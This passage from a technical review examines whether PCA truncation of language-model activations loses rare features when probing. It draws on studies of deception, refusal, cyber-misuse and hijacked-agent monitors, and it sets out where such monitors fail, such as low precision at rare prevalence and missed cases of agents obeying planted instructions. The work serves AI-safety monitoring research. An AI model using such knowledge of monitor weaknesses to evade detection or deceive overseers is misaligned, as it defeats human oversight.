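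These results all come from one layer of one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars therefore describe their strongest claims as narrow. They also regard Confirm as uninformative because the full-width probe already did well on it.

### A survey of 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues cover many more properties, including whether a headline made the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. They probed the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and used validation data to tune both the penalty for full-width logistic regression and the number of components, k, for PCA regression. With balanced classes, full-width logistic regression had the highest test AUROC more often than any of the other four methods. Similarly, Boot and Keijsers found that ridge usually beat PCR on economic series.

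A count of wins doesn't measure how much PCA regression lost by. Because the study was about sparse autoencoders, its main comparisons pool the five standard methods, using whichever did best on validation data for each task. The core results on Llama-3.1-8B use the same design.

Kantamneni and colleagues come closest to reporting a separate PCA score in an experiment on 60 of the tasks, where they joined the top 20 components of every token in the prompt into one long vector. Compared with a full-width probe on the last token, AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.99 for detecting the phrase "living room", from 0.83 to 0.66 for commonsense moral judgements, and from 0.89 to 0.54 for commonsense physics. Overfitting may explain much of the drop, because the joined vectors can have thousands of entries. But the pattern also fits the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, which suggest that the leading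 components keep simple features and lose complex ones.

The class-imbalance runs, in which between 5% and 95% of the training and test examples were positive, look more relevant to rare features. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes to the standard methods brought no meaningful improvement at any proportion of positives. But these runs also pool the standard methods, so we can't tell from them whether truncation hurts performance more at 5% than at 50%. Anyone with the scores for each method could check this without training anything new.

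### Direct comparisons with the full activation

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared truncated and full-width linear probes trained on Llama-3-8B to tell machine-written text from human writing. They used 16 collections that differed in domain, language, generator and task. For each collection, they computed principal components from 1,500 training texts, half of them machine-written, and kept the top 100 components. The probes' performance was nearly identical with and without PCA.

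It is unsurprising that truncation did not hurt here, because human and machine text in Wikipedia articles visibly separate along the first two components from layer 6 onwards. The property is therefore one of the largest sources of variation in the data. Some of that variation could be superficial. In a similar dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found that machine text tended to end in a full stop and human text in a space, and that a full-width probe trained on that dataset responded mainly to punctuation. Quaremba and colleagues also read the last token's activation, but their probes beat other detectors by up to 11 points of AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of text, which would be hard to achieve with punctuation alone.

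Yao and colleagues found that truncation caused only a small loss for rhetorical questions at every layer they tested, but they checked this only for difference-of-means probes, which are much less sensitive to truncation than trained probes. Unlike the best linear probe, a difference-of-means probe does not divide the shift along each component by that component's variance, so it makes little use of low-variance components even without truncation.

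Suppose that a feature shifts the first of two components by 3, where the variance within each class is 9, and the second by 0.3, where the variance is 0.01. Dropping the second component lowers the AUROC of a difference-of-means probe from 0.762 to 0.760, but lowers that of the best linear probe from 0.99 to 0.76.

Yao and colleagues extend their conclusion to logistic regression and support vector machines because the 64th component explains well under 1% of the variance and later ones explain even less. But there are thousands of later components, and together they can explain a large share. If the variance of the jth component were proportional to 1/j over 4,096 components, the 64th would explain 0.2% of the total and the later ones together would explain 47%. On the Twitter data, the trained probes reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 with 64 components, while the difference-of-means probe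 reached about 0.8. The trained probes therefore weight the components differently, so they might also lose more from truncation.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, varied k for trained probes. He asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, many of them about events after its training data ended. The model refused to answer 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. Kazei used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether it would refuse or answer wrongly. Accuracy varied by at most five percentage points as k went from 4 to 64. With two components it was 87%, compared with 73% for always predicting a wrong answer.

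Five points matter here because the probe beat the best prediction from the question's wording by only 7.4 points. The sweep also stopped at 64 components, so it didn't include the full activation. Kazei found the same stability when he predicted whether an answer would be correct, but there the probe was at most about 3 points better than predicting from the question's wording, so truncation had little signal to remove.

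Another of Kazei's results gives more support to the view that truncation does little harm in practice. He found a direction that makes the model begin its answer with "As", the usual opening of its refusals. Pushing the activation along this direction made the next token a refusal opening for all 30 questions he tried, which the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. The 16 components he normally kept hold at most 14% of the direction's squared length, yet combining the direction with the probe left the probe's AUROC unchanged at 0.94. PCA can therefore drop most of a direction that drives a behaviour and still keep enough correlated signal to predict that behaviour, at least when it is common in the data.

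The clearest loss appears in the experiment with the most data. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) predicted the complexity of general text, using 250,000 training passages that GPT-4.1-mini had scored from 0 to 10. A full-width probe on Gemma-2-2B had a correlation of 0.79 with these scores and explained 62% of their variance. With 200 components, the correlation was 0.72 and the probe explained 52% of the variance. With 400, the figures were 0.76 and 58%. The components are accurate because there are more than a hundred passages per dimension, so nearly all of this loss is omission error.

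Some researchers truncate without testing how it affects performance. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into the written reasoning of Gemma-2-9B and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow them. They joined the activations of three tokens into a vector of 10,752 numbers and kept 128 principal components, which held 52.7% of the variance. They attribute this figure to redundancy between the three positions, but redundancy would normally let a few components hold more of the variance. Their probes detected ignored errors with an AUROC of 0.85, but without a comparison at full width, it is unclear how much, if at all, truncation hurt performance.

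### Why a full-width probe can hide the loss

A probe with access to 4,096 dimensions may use only some of them. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights always produces a weight vector in the space spanned by the training activations, because any part of the vector at right angles to that space would increase the penalty without changing any training score. With 231 centred examples, this space has at most 230 dimensions, so for the probes that Yoo and Skapars trained on Roleplaying, keeping 100 components removes at most 130 usable dimensions rather than 3,996.

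Truncating to 100 components has no effect when they are computed from 100 texts or fewer, because the components then contain everything those texts span. Quaremba and colleagues report that their probes come close to peak performance with fewer than 100 training texts. This is evidence that the task needs few labels, but it doesn't show that truncation is harmless.

The penalty also shrinks low-variance components more than high-variance ones, as it does in ridge regression. So a full-width probe trained on a few hundred examples is already biased towards the leading components, and removing the rest changes it little. The best linear probe, which the theorems use for comparison, could still be much better than both the full-width and truncated probes.

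This distinction hardly matters to someone with only those few hundred examples, because the full-width probe is their realistic alternative, but it does matter to anyone using small losses as evidence of where the signal lies. The text-complexity experiment is consistent with this explanation, since 250,000 labels are enough to learn weights for low-variance directions and truncation caused a visible loss. But this is only one experiment, and complexity may simply be spread over more components than rhetorical questions or refusals are.

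### From common features to rare ones

The studies with yes-or-no labels have similar class proportions, and the researchers generally computed the components from the same kind of curated data.

| Study | Property | Examples used for components | Share with the property | Width p | Components k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and Skapars | Deception | 231 | 74% | 4,096 | 100 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 tasks | Up to 1,024 | Balanced; 5% to 95% in the imbalance runs | 3,584 | 1 to 100 |
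| Quaremba and colleagues | Machine-written text | 1,500 | 50% | 4,096 | 100 |
| Yao and colleagues | Rhetorical questions | 3,200 (Twitter); 384 (Reddit) | 47%; 63% | 5,120 and 8,192 | 64 |
| Kazei | Refusal | About 440 | 27% | 2,048 | 4 to 64 |

Except in the imbalance runs, the rarer class makes up at least a quarter of the examples, so the feature has nearly as much variance as its shift can produce. If the feature were present in one example in a thousand, the same shift would create 1/250 as much variance as in a balanced set. Even at 5%, the lowest share Kantamneni and colleagues tried, the feature has 48 times as much variance as it would at one in a thousand.

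A difference of that size can easily determine whether PCA keeps the feature. If the variance of the jth component is proportional to 1/j and nothing else varies along the feature's direction, a feature that ranks about 11th in a balanced set would rank about 2,800th if it appeared in one example in a thousand. A successful check on the balanced set would not reveal this drop in rank.

The deception experiment is a partial exception, because Yoo and Skapars took its components from one dataset and tested on others. But 74% of the Roleplaying responses were deceptive, so PCA had many examples from which to find any directions that different kinds of deception share. If deception had occurred at a rate of one in a thousand, a set of 231 responses would most likely have contained no deceptive responses.

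None of this undermines the practical view for a researcher who can collect plenty of positive examples and compute the components from them, even if the feature is rare when the probe is used. But the evidence does not cover components computed from ordinary text where the feature hardly ever occurs. The text-complexity experiment is the only one here that used a large general corpus, and it did not test a rare feature, since every passage has some level of complexity.

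## What labels change when the feature is rare

When a probe on the principal components of ordinary text misses a rare feature, the activations may contain too little information about it, or PCA may be unable to find its direction without labels. In the second case, a researcher who has labels can recover the feature from the same activations.

In the earlier example, the feature has a prevalence of 1% and a shift of δ = 3 noise standard deviations, in activations of width 4,096. With uniform noise, PCA reaches its threshold at 516,000 activations, where the overlap between the leading component and the feature is still zero. Suppose someone has labelled all 516,000.

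### The same activations with labels

The simplest method that uses labels is the difference of means, here between n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. It equals the true shift, of length δ, plus noise with variance 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ in each of the p coordinates. The noise adds about p(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) to the squared length, nearly all of it at right angles to the shift, so the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

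$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + p\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}$$

With 5,160 positives and 510,840 negatives, the noise term is 0.8 and δ² is 9. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.92, and probes along the two directions have the same AUROC to two decimals, 0.98. In this idealised model, the activations therefore contain ample information about the feature at the point where PCA fails to detect it.

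Since 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ = 1/(nπ(1 − π)), the expression equals 1/(1 + γ/θ), the overlap for partial least squares. This overlap has no threshold, so the squared cosine declines smoothly as positives become scarcer, though it can still become very small.

| Labelled positives | Squared cosine, ample negatives | AUROC, ample negatives | AUROC, equal number of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
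| 100 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

With about 1,200 labelled positives, we can match the overlap of 0.73 that PCA gets from 2 million unlabelled activations. Finding that many by labelling random examples would mean reading about 120,000 texts at a prevalence of 1%, or 1.2 million at 0.1%.

Negative examples are easy to collect, but adding more helps only up to a point. Going from equal numbers of positives and negatives to unlimited negatives halves the noise term, as does doubling both classes.

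### Rebalancing the data

A researcher who can collect positives can also use them to help PCA find the feature. Raising the share of positives from 1% to 50% makes the feature's variance about 25 times larger, which lowers PCA's threshold from 516,000 activations to 810. PCA on a contrast set, half of which has the feature, can therefore find a direction that PCA on the same amount of ordinary text would miss.

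When the researcher knows which examples are positive, the difference of means works better than PCA because it uses the labels. With 810 balanced examples, PCA's squared cosine is still zero, while the difference of means has a squared cosine of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.88. With 2,000 balanced examples, the squared cosines are 0.31 for PCA and 0.52 for the difference of means. Rebalancing for PCA makes more sense when the researcher can raise the prevalence without labelling individual examples.

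Rebalancing also requires new positive examples. Copies of ten positives contain the same ten noise vectors, so PCA on a set padded with copies would mostly find those ten examples. Giving positives more weight when fitting a full-width probe does not reliably help either. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares linear probes with and without this weighting on two heavily imbalanced sets of harmful content. Weighting raised AUROC by 0.4 percentage points on one set and lowered it by 0.2 on the other, and it lowered AUROC on both when the researchers transferred the probes to other models.

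### Principal components of activation differences

Running PCA on activation differences was an early way to use contrast. Zou and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 as linear artificial tomography. They prompted a model about a concept, subtracted activations in pairs, and took the first principal component of the differences as the concept's direction.

How well PCA on paired differences works in theory depends on how the researcher forms the pairs. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version with matched positive and negative examples, in which each difference gets a random sign. The signs matter because PCA normally subtracts the mean first. If every difference is positive minus negative, the mean is the feature itself, so subtracting it removes the feature. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*,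 point out that if the shift is identical in every pair, no variance remains and the first component is undefined.

With random signs, the differences have noise variance 2 and extra variance δ² along the feature, so the spike strength is δ²/2. In the running example, this is 4.5, and PCA reaches its threshold at about 200 pairs. Pairs that share a topic do even better, because subtraction cancels the topic. But the plain average of the same 200 differences, without random signs, already has a squared cosine of 0.18 with the feature direction.

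Pairing activations at random, regardless of label, and taking their differences has no advantage over ordinary PCA. The difference between two independent activations has twice the covariance of a single activation, so the leading population component is the same.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors for 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models, with 72 positive and 72 negative training texts per concept. The mean AUROC was 0.94 for both difference of means and trained linear probes, 0.71 for tomography with random pairs, and 0.65 for the first principal component of the positive examples. Adding 3,600 negatives to the evaluation, so that about 1% of the texts were positive, substantially lowered the F1 scores of tomography and PCA (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct). Both methods used a single component and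 no labels to weight it, so the result is weak evidence about a regression on 100 components.

Im and Li compared the methods for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour. The mean of the differences gave higher accuracy than their first principal component on all seven behaviours tested. On the corrigibility data, the PCA direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction along which the two classes differed. That would be just as bad for detection as for steering, although Im and Li's proof that the mean is optimal concerns steering.

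Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found that tomography on GPT-4o did well in some low-data settings but levelled off below the score they got by asking the model the question directly. Taking differences only between examples of opposite classes helped little or not at all. One would expect omission error to produce this kind of plateau.

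### Positives made to order

Researchers often generate examples of a rare behaviour because few occur naturally. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent classifier on a large model's activations, using over a million labelled stretches of text. Many came from an automated attacker that tried to make models assist with hacking. The researchers gave harmful and benign stretches equal weight in training, regardless of their proportions in ordinary use.

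Manufactured positives may share a style that natural ones lack. Suppose that this style shifts the activation by an amount s, at right angles to the feature. The difference of means then converges to the sum of the two shifts, and its squared cosine with the feature cannot exceed

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+s^2}$$

however many examples the researcher generates. If s is twice δ, the limit is 0.2, and the AUROC on natural positives is 0.83. An unlimited supply of such synthetic positives is worth about as much as 100 natural ones. On held-out synthetic examples the same probe would have an AUROC of almost exactly 1, so only natural positives would reveal the problem. PCA on the synthetic set would be misled in the same way, since the style would have four times the variance of the feature.

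The interpretability company Goodfire met this problem in practice. For *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, its researchers built detectors of personal information from synthetic messages, because they could not train on customers' data, and tested them on real messages to Rakuten's AI agent. Recall fell much more on real data for classifiers using raw activations than for those using sparse-autoencoder features. This differs from most earlier comparisons, and the researchers suggest that the gap between synthetic and real data was unusually large.

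A few synthetic examples can still help. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write variations on one to ten real spam emails. For the five best probes, doubling the set this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Performance declined when they multiplied the set by 10 or 20, especially if they started with very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were nearly alike, and the probes appeared to learn the style of the generated text.

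### How many positives real probes need

Tillman and Mossing measured how AUROC improves with the number of positive examples for harassment, violence, factual errors and the sentiment of film reviews. Ordinary probes on the last token needed a lot of data to beat a direct question to the model, which needs no positives. The most data-efficient method combined the two by appending a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and fitting a probe to the activation at the end of the prompt. Its advantage was greatest when labels were scarce. The question may help by making the model represent the property more strongly. In the difference-of-means formula, doubling δ has the same effect as quadrupling the number of labels.

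However, they always balanced the training set, so probes trained on fewer positives also had fewer negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept the negatives, which is closer to what happens when someone has caught a model misbehaving only a few times. They used 1,750 negatives for spam on Gemma-2-9B and 340 for dishonest answers on Llama-3.3-70B. With one to ten positives, using all the negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

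The formula gives a gain of similar size at ten positives but predicts a larger one at 100. Real probes probably come close to their best performance with fewer positives than the running example does. Most of the benefit disappeared when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages. With one to ten positives, AUROC rose by only 0.012, and the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 0.031.

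Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, suggests why a few positives can be enough on one test and too few on another. He trained probes on balanced synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow instructions. Within a single kind of conversation, the probes made half of their eventual gain in AUROC with about 7 to 11 examples for each property. In the running example, the difference of means would need about 190. Either the shifts in his data are much larger than three standard deviations, or the noise is concentrated in far fewer directions than the formula assumes.

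The three properties differed in how well probes transferred between kinds of conversation. Probes trained on real examples of one kind and tested on real examples of the others had a median AUROC of 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for instruction following. Ten known cases of a rare behaviour may all come from one or two kinds of situation, in which case their variety could matter more than their number.

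Probes need far more labels for harder distinctions. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and the same statement with a wrong answer. They trained probes on 32 to a million balanced labels. On true and false statements, probes needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to the best AUROC for that model on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters), and 240 on the largest (72 billion).

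The difference-of-means formula implies that probes on wider activations should need more labels unless δ² grows at least as fast as the width p. The fall in the number of labels needed therefore supports the econometricians' assumption that signals strengthen with width, but only weakly, because these probes use activations from every layer and token. Even a balanced set of 240 labels includes 120 positives, and finding that many in ordinary text would mean searching about 120,000 examples at a prevalence of 0.1%.

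Neither these experiments nor the imbalance runs of Kantamneni and colleagues show whether PCR's performance drops more than a full-width probe's as positives become rare. Nobody appears to have published that comparison using principal components computed from ordinary text.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC does not depend on how common the feature is, but a monitor's false alarms do. If a monitor detects a share TPR of the positives and wrongly flags a share FPR of the negatives, the share of its alarms that are correct, called precision, is

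$$\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose one response in a thousand is deceptive, and a monitor flags 90% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 responses, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. At a prevalence of 1%, 47.6% of alarms are correct, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates in an example about fraud prevention. If its scores are Gaussian with equal variance, the monitor has an almost perfect AUROC of 0.995 at either prevalence.

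The numbers are worse for the difference-of-means probes in the running example. Each row assumes plenty of negative examples and an alarm level that flags 1% of them.

| Probe direction estimated from | AUROC | Positives detected | Precision at π = 1% | Precision at π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 positives | 0.62 | 3% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 100 positives | 0.82 | 15% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 positives | 0.96 | 56% | 36% | 5% |
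| True direction known | 0.98 | 75% | 43% | 7% |

When the number of positive examples increases from 100 to 1,000, AUROC rises by 0.14 and the detection rate almost quadruples. A drop in AUROC that looks tolerable in a truncation experiment can therefore remove most of a monitor's value at a low false-alarm rate.

Tests of actual monitors show the same gap. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors that read records of an agent's tool calls, not its activations. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2%, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. Changing the mix of easy and hard negatives varied that figure from 3.9% to 11.7%. Alfano and colleagues' activation monitor detected 93.1% of harmful stretches of text with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. If the same rates applied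 to whole sessions and one in a thousand were harmful, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. The benign sessions were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a more extreme result. An activation monitor predicted whether an agent would obey instructions that an attacker had planted in its data, with an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts. But at the threshold Gao had set in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The test was strict because each case comprised ten attempts, and a false alarm on any of them counted against the whole case. If attempts were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would give a set of ten a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

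Plentiful negatives solve part of this problem. By Gao's formula, certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent negatives, and a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000, which ordinary traffic can supply. Measuring the detection rate, however, requires positives held out of training. If a monitor catches all ten held-out positives, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at the same confidence level.

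### Truncated or full-width probes

With few positives, truncation could help a lot, because a difference of means computed on k component scores picks up noise from k directions instead of p. In the formula, k therefore replaces p. If the top 100 components contained the whole feature, ten positives and ample negatives would give an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.62 at full width.

Truncation can help even when the components contain only part of the feature. In the running example, 100 components work better than the full activation if they contain more than 17% of the feature's squared length with ten positives, 26% with 100, and 70% with 1,000. A random set of 100 directions contains 2.4%, and the top components contain little more when the feature is far below PCA's threshold. At 2.4%, the AUROC with ten positives is 0.52.

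| Method | Labels | Unlabelled data | Main danger with a rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k PCR | Fewest, if the components contain the feature | Up to millions of activations from ordinary text; far fewer from text rich in the feature | The components omit the feature, and no number of labels restores it |
| Ridge or logistic regression at full width | More positives, plus some to choose the penalty | None | Overfitting with a light penalty |
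| Difference of means at full width | More positives, but no penalty to choose | None | Little use of low-variance directions |

The two full-width methods are closely related, because the ridge probe's weights approach the direction of the difference of means as the penalty grows. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the difference of means a "pattern", the direction in which activations move when a concept changes, and a linear probe a "filter", the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. The two directions are the same when the noise is uniform. Otherwise the filter is better in principle, but a researcher has to learn how the noise varies as well as how the feature shifts the activation. The two methods performed equally well in AxBench with 72 positive examples per concept.

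Unlabelled text could supply the missing information about the noise. A researcher can estimate the shift from a few positives, estimate the covariance from ordinary activations, and multiply the shift by the inverse covariance. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies a correction of this kind within the top 200 components. The stated reason is that the width of 2,304 exceeds the number of training examples, though the paper also describes 10,000 examples per concept. With millions of unlabelled activations, a researcher can apply the correction at full width without discarding any directions. The few positives are then needed only to estimate the shift, and the squared cosine formula still applies after the noise is rescaled, with D² in place of δ².

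## Where activations break the theory's assumptions

The threshold of 516,000 activations in the running example assumes that activations are independent and that noise has the same variance in every direction. Real activations meet neither condition, and they depart from the theory in other ways. Some departures make the leading components easier to estimate, while others make those components less likely to contain a rare feature.

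### A spectrum without a gap

In the spiked model, a few large eigenvalues stand above a flat floor, so the natural choice of k is the number of spikes. Activations have no such floor. According to *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), their eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, in which the variance of component j is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits this law to activations inside the feed-forward layers and reports exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3 for LLaMA models. Word frequencies may be one cause, since *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law for token embeddings from how often each token occurs.

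The power law does not fit perfectly. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) measures how well it fits at each layer and treats bumps, kinks and plateaus as structure that the power law misses. A bump might suggest a value for k, but a rare feature need not be among the first k components.

A declining spectrum makes the leading components easy to estimate. For Gaussian data and large n, the squared sine of the angle between the kth sample and population components is about

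$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{\lambda_j\lambda_k}{(\lambda_j-\lambda_k)^2}$$

With α = 1.2 and a width of 4,096, the sum is about 5 for the first component and 23,000 for the 100th. Five hundred activations are enough to estimate the first component accurately, but the 100th needs about 230,000 to reduce its squared sine to 0.1, because its neighbours have almost the same variance. A probe on the top 100 components loses signal only when they mix with components below the cut-off, not with one another. With 2 million activations, mixing across the cut-off is negligible.

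Omission error, however, gets worse. Suppose the running example's feature, which has a prevalence of 1% and a shift of three noise standard deviations, lies along a component that would otherwise rank 1,000th. The feature raises that component's variance by 9%. In uniform noise this would make it the leading component, but in a spectrum with α = 1.2 it moves up only to about 930th. If the feature were present in half of the examples, the component would rank about 375th, and more data would not change either rank.

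### A few enormous activations

*Spectral Lens* (2026) notes that researchers have long observed a few dominant directions in language-model representations. The most extreme come from massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. These values create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention from later tokens almost regardless of content.

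Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of massive activations in ten models on Wikipedia text. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. For six of the models, they recomputed the components after leaving out certain tokens.

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
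|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | 92% | 88% | 88% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Llama, the dominant component is itself a rare feature, one that marks first positions. These made up about 1.3% of the tokens, so to account for 97% of the variance, their activations must lie about 47 times as far from the other activations as a typical activation lies from the mean. PCA finds this feature at once because that distance is so large.

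The component is nearly useless for ordinary probing. Delisle and Tan trained full-width probes on four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Removing the first component changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. A probe on that component alone scored 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for guessing. But the models depend heavily on the component for next-token prediction. Deleting it from Qwen-2.5-7B raised the average loss from 2.6 to 8.4. In Llama, replacing its value with the average for the same token position left the loss unchanged, so nearly all of the component's contribution to prediction is positional.

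A probe on 100 components loses only one of them to such a direction, which hardly matters. But a researcher who chooses k to retain 95% of the variance would keep only one component in Llama, the wrong one. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders. Delisle and Tan trained one on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

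Green and Romanov's theorems need slightly more than four finite moments. Any real set of activations has those, but the limiting formulas can be far off when about 1% of the tokens determine almost the whole covariance. Dropping the first position fixes this in GPT-2 and Llama but not in Pythia or Qwen. Dividing each activation by its length is a more general remedy, though it discards any information in the length. The first component's share of the variance also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it accounted for 5% in the embeddings, 93% at layer 3 and 6% after the final normalisation.

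### Tokens from the same text

A corpus of 2 million tokens contains far fewer than 2 million independent observations. We saw that serial correlation can push a real factor out of the retained components in economic forecasts. In activations, the damage depends on how many consecutive tokens the feature stays active for.

Suppose the corpus consists of 2,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the running example's feature is present throughout 1% of the documents. PCA then has only 20 positive documents. If the noise in each coordinate has a correlation of 0.05 between tokens of the same document, averaging over a document reduces the noise variance to about 5%. PCA on the 2,000 averages finds a direction whose squared overlap with the feature is 0.15, compared with 0.73 for 2 million independent activations. If the noise were independent between tokens, the squared overlap for the averages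 would be 0.98. For a persistent feature, the number of documents therefore matters as well as the number of tokens, and adding new documents helps more than using longer ones.

Tokens also repeat, and that can leave a threshold that no amount of text removes. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, derives it for a simple model of sequences. The vocabulary has V tokens, each with a fixed embedding of width p. Half of the embeddings have mean μ and half have mean −μ, and each token has its own noise vector, drawn once, with variance 1 per coordinate. A sequence has T positions, and the T × T matrix R holds the correlations between the classes of tokens at different positions. The model represents the sequence by a weighted average of its embeddings, with weights w that sum to one. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is then

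$$\rho = \|\mu\|^2\,\frac{w^\top R\,w}{w^\top w}$$

Let ν = p/V be the ratio of width to vocabulary size. With unlimited sequences, the leading component carries a trace of μ only if

$$\rho > \nu + \sqrt{\nu}$$

and its squared overlap with μ is then 1 − ν/(ρ − ν)². More sequences do not help below this threshold because they reuse the same V noise vectors, whose chance pattern is part of the population covariance. With a finite number of sequences, the signal must also clear a second threshold that depends on γ.

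For GPT-2, with a width of 768 and 50,257 tokens, ν is 0.015 and the threshold is 0.14. For Gemma-2-2B, the threshold is 0.10. With one token per sequence, ρ equals the spike strength θ, which is 0.089 in the running example, below both thresholds. Seddik's result covers only classes of equal size, but if it extended to rare features, PCA on single tokens would never find the feature in this example.

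Averaging over tokens can recover the feature. If all T tokens share the same class, a plain average multiplies ρ by T, so ten tokens would raise ρ from 0.089 to 0.89, and the squared overlap in GPT-2 would be 0.98. If only L of the T positions share the signal and the rest are unrelated, a plain average multiplies ρ by (L² + T − L)/T, while weights concentrated on the L positions multiply it by L. For a lie that takes up 5 tokens of a 200-token response, these factors are 1.1 and 5. Averaging over the whole response, as Yoo and Skapars did, could therefore lose most of the possible gain when the signal is brief.

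Seddik's simulations match the formulas closely, but they follow the same simplified model. In a real language model, context changes a token's activation each time it occurs, so after the embedding layer there are far more than V noise vectors, which should lower the threshold. Uneven word frequencies have the opposite effect. Seddik draws the tokens of a class equally often, but in ordinary text a single token that makes up 1% of the total would add a variance of about 7.7 along its own direction at GPT-2's width, compared with an average noise variance of 1. Many such directions could keep a rare feature out of the leading components.

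### More features than dimensions

Factor models assume a small, fixed number of factors. Interpretability researchers often assume the superposition hypothesis, which is almost the reverse. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) restates it as the hypothesis that each activation is a sum of sparse features that far outnumber the dimensions and lie in nearly orthogonal directions.

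Seddik's formula applies here if we treat the other features as the noise. Suppose there are M independent features in random directions, all equally common and equally large, and no other noise. With ν = p/M, each feature has a strength of ν, which is always below the threshold of ν + √ν. No principal component would align with any individual feature, even with unlimited data. To have its own component, a feature would need 1 + √(M/p) times the variance of a typical one, or about six times with 100,000 features and a width of 4,096.

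A regression on many components can still use part of the signal, but truncation makes features harder to detect. If 100 of the 100,000 features are active at any time, a typical feature has a separability D² of p/100, or 41, at full width, which gives an AUROC of almost exactly 1. On the top k components, D² is k/100 on average, so keeping 100 components reduces D² to 1 and the AUROC to 0.76.

Real features differ in size and frequency, and many occur together. Co-occurrence could make a rare feature easier to detect if it usually appears with larger features that the leading components retain, although the probe might then be detecting the larger features instead. Still, if superposition is even roughly right, we should not expect a rare feature of average size to have its own principal component.

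### Directions that are unusual in shape

A direction can stand out by the shape of its distribution as well as by its variance. A rare feature, for example, produces a lopsided, and therefore non-Gaussian, distribution. Independent component analysis (ICA) rescales the principal components to equal variance, then searches for rotated axes along which the data are as non-Gaussian as possible.

Excess kurtosis is a common measure of non-Gaussianity. It is zero for a Gaussian distribution and positive when extreme values are more frequent. In the running example, it is 0.64 along the feature. Rescaling removes the 9% extra variance that PCA relies on but leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so ICA could in principle find a feature that PCA ranks 1,000th.

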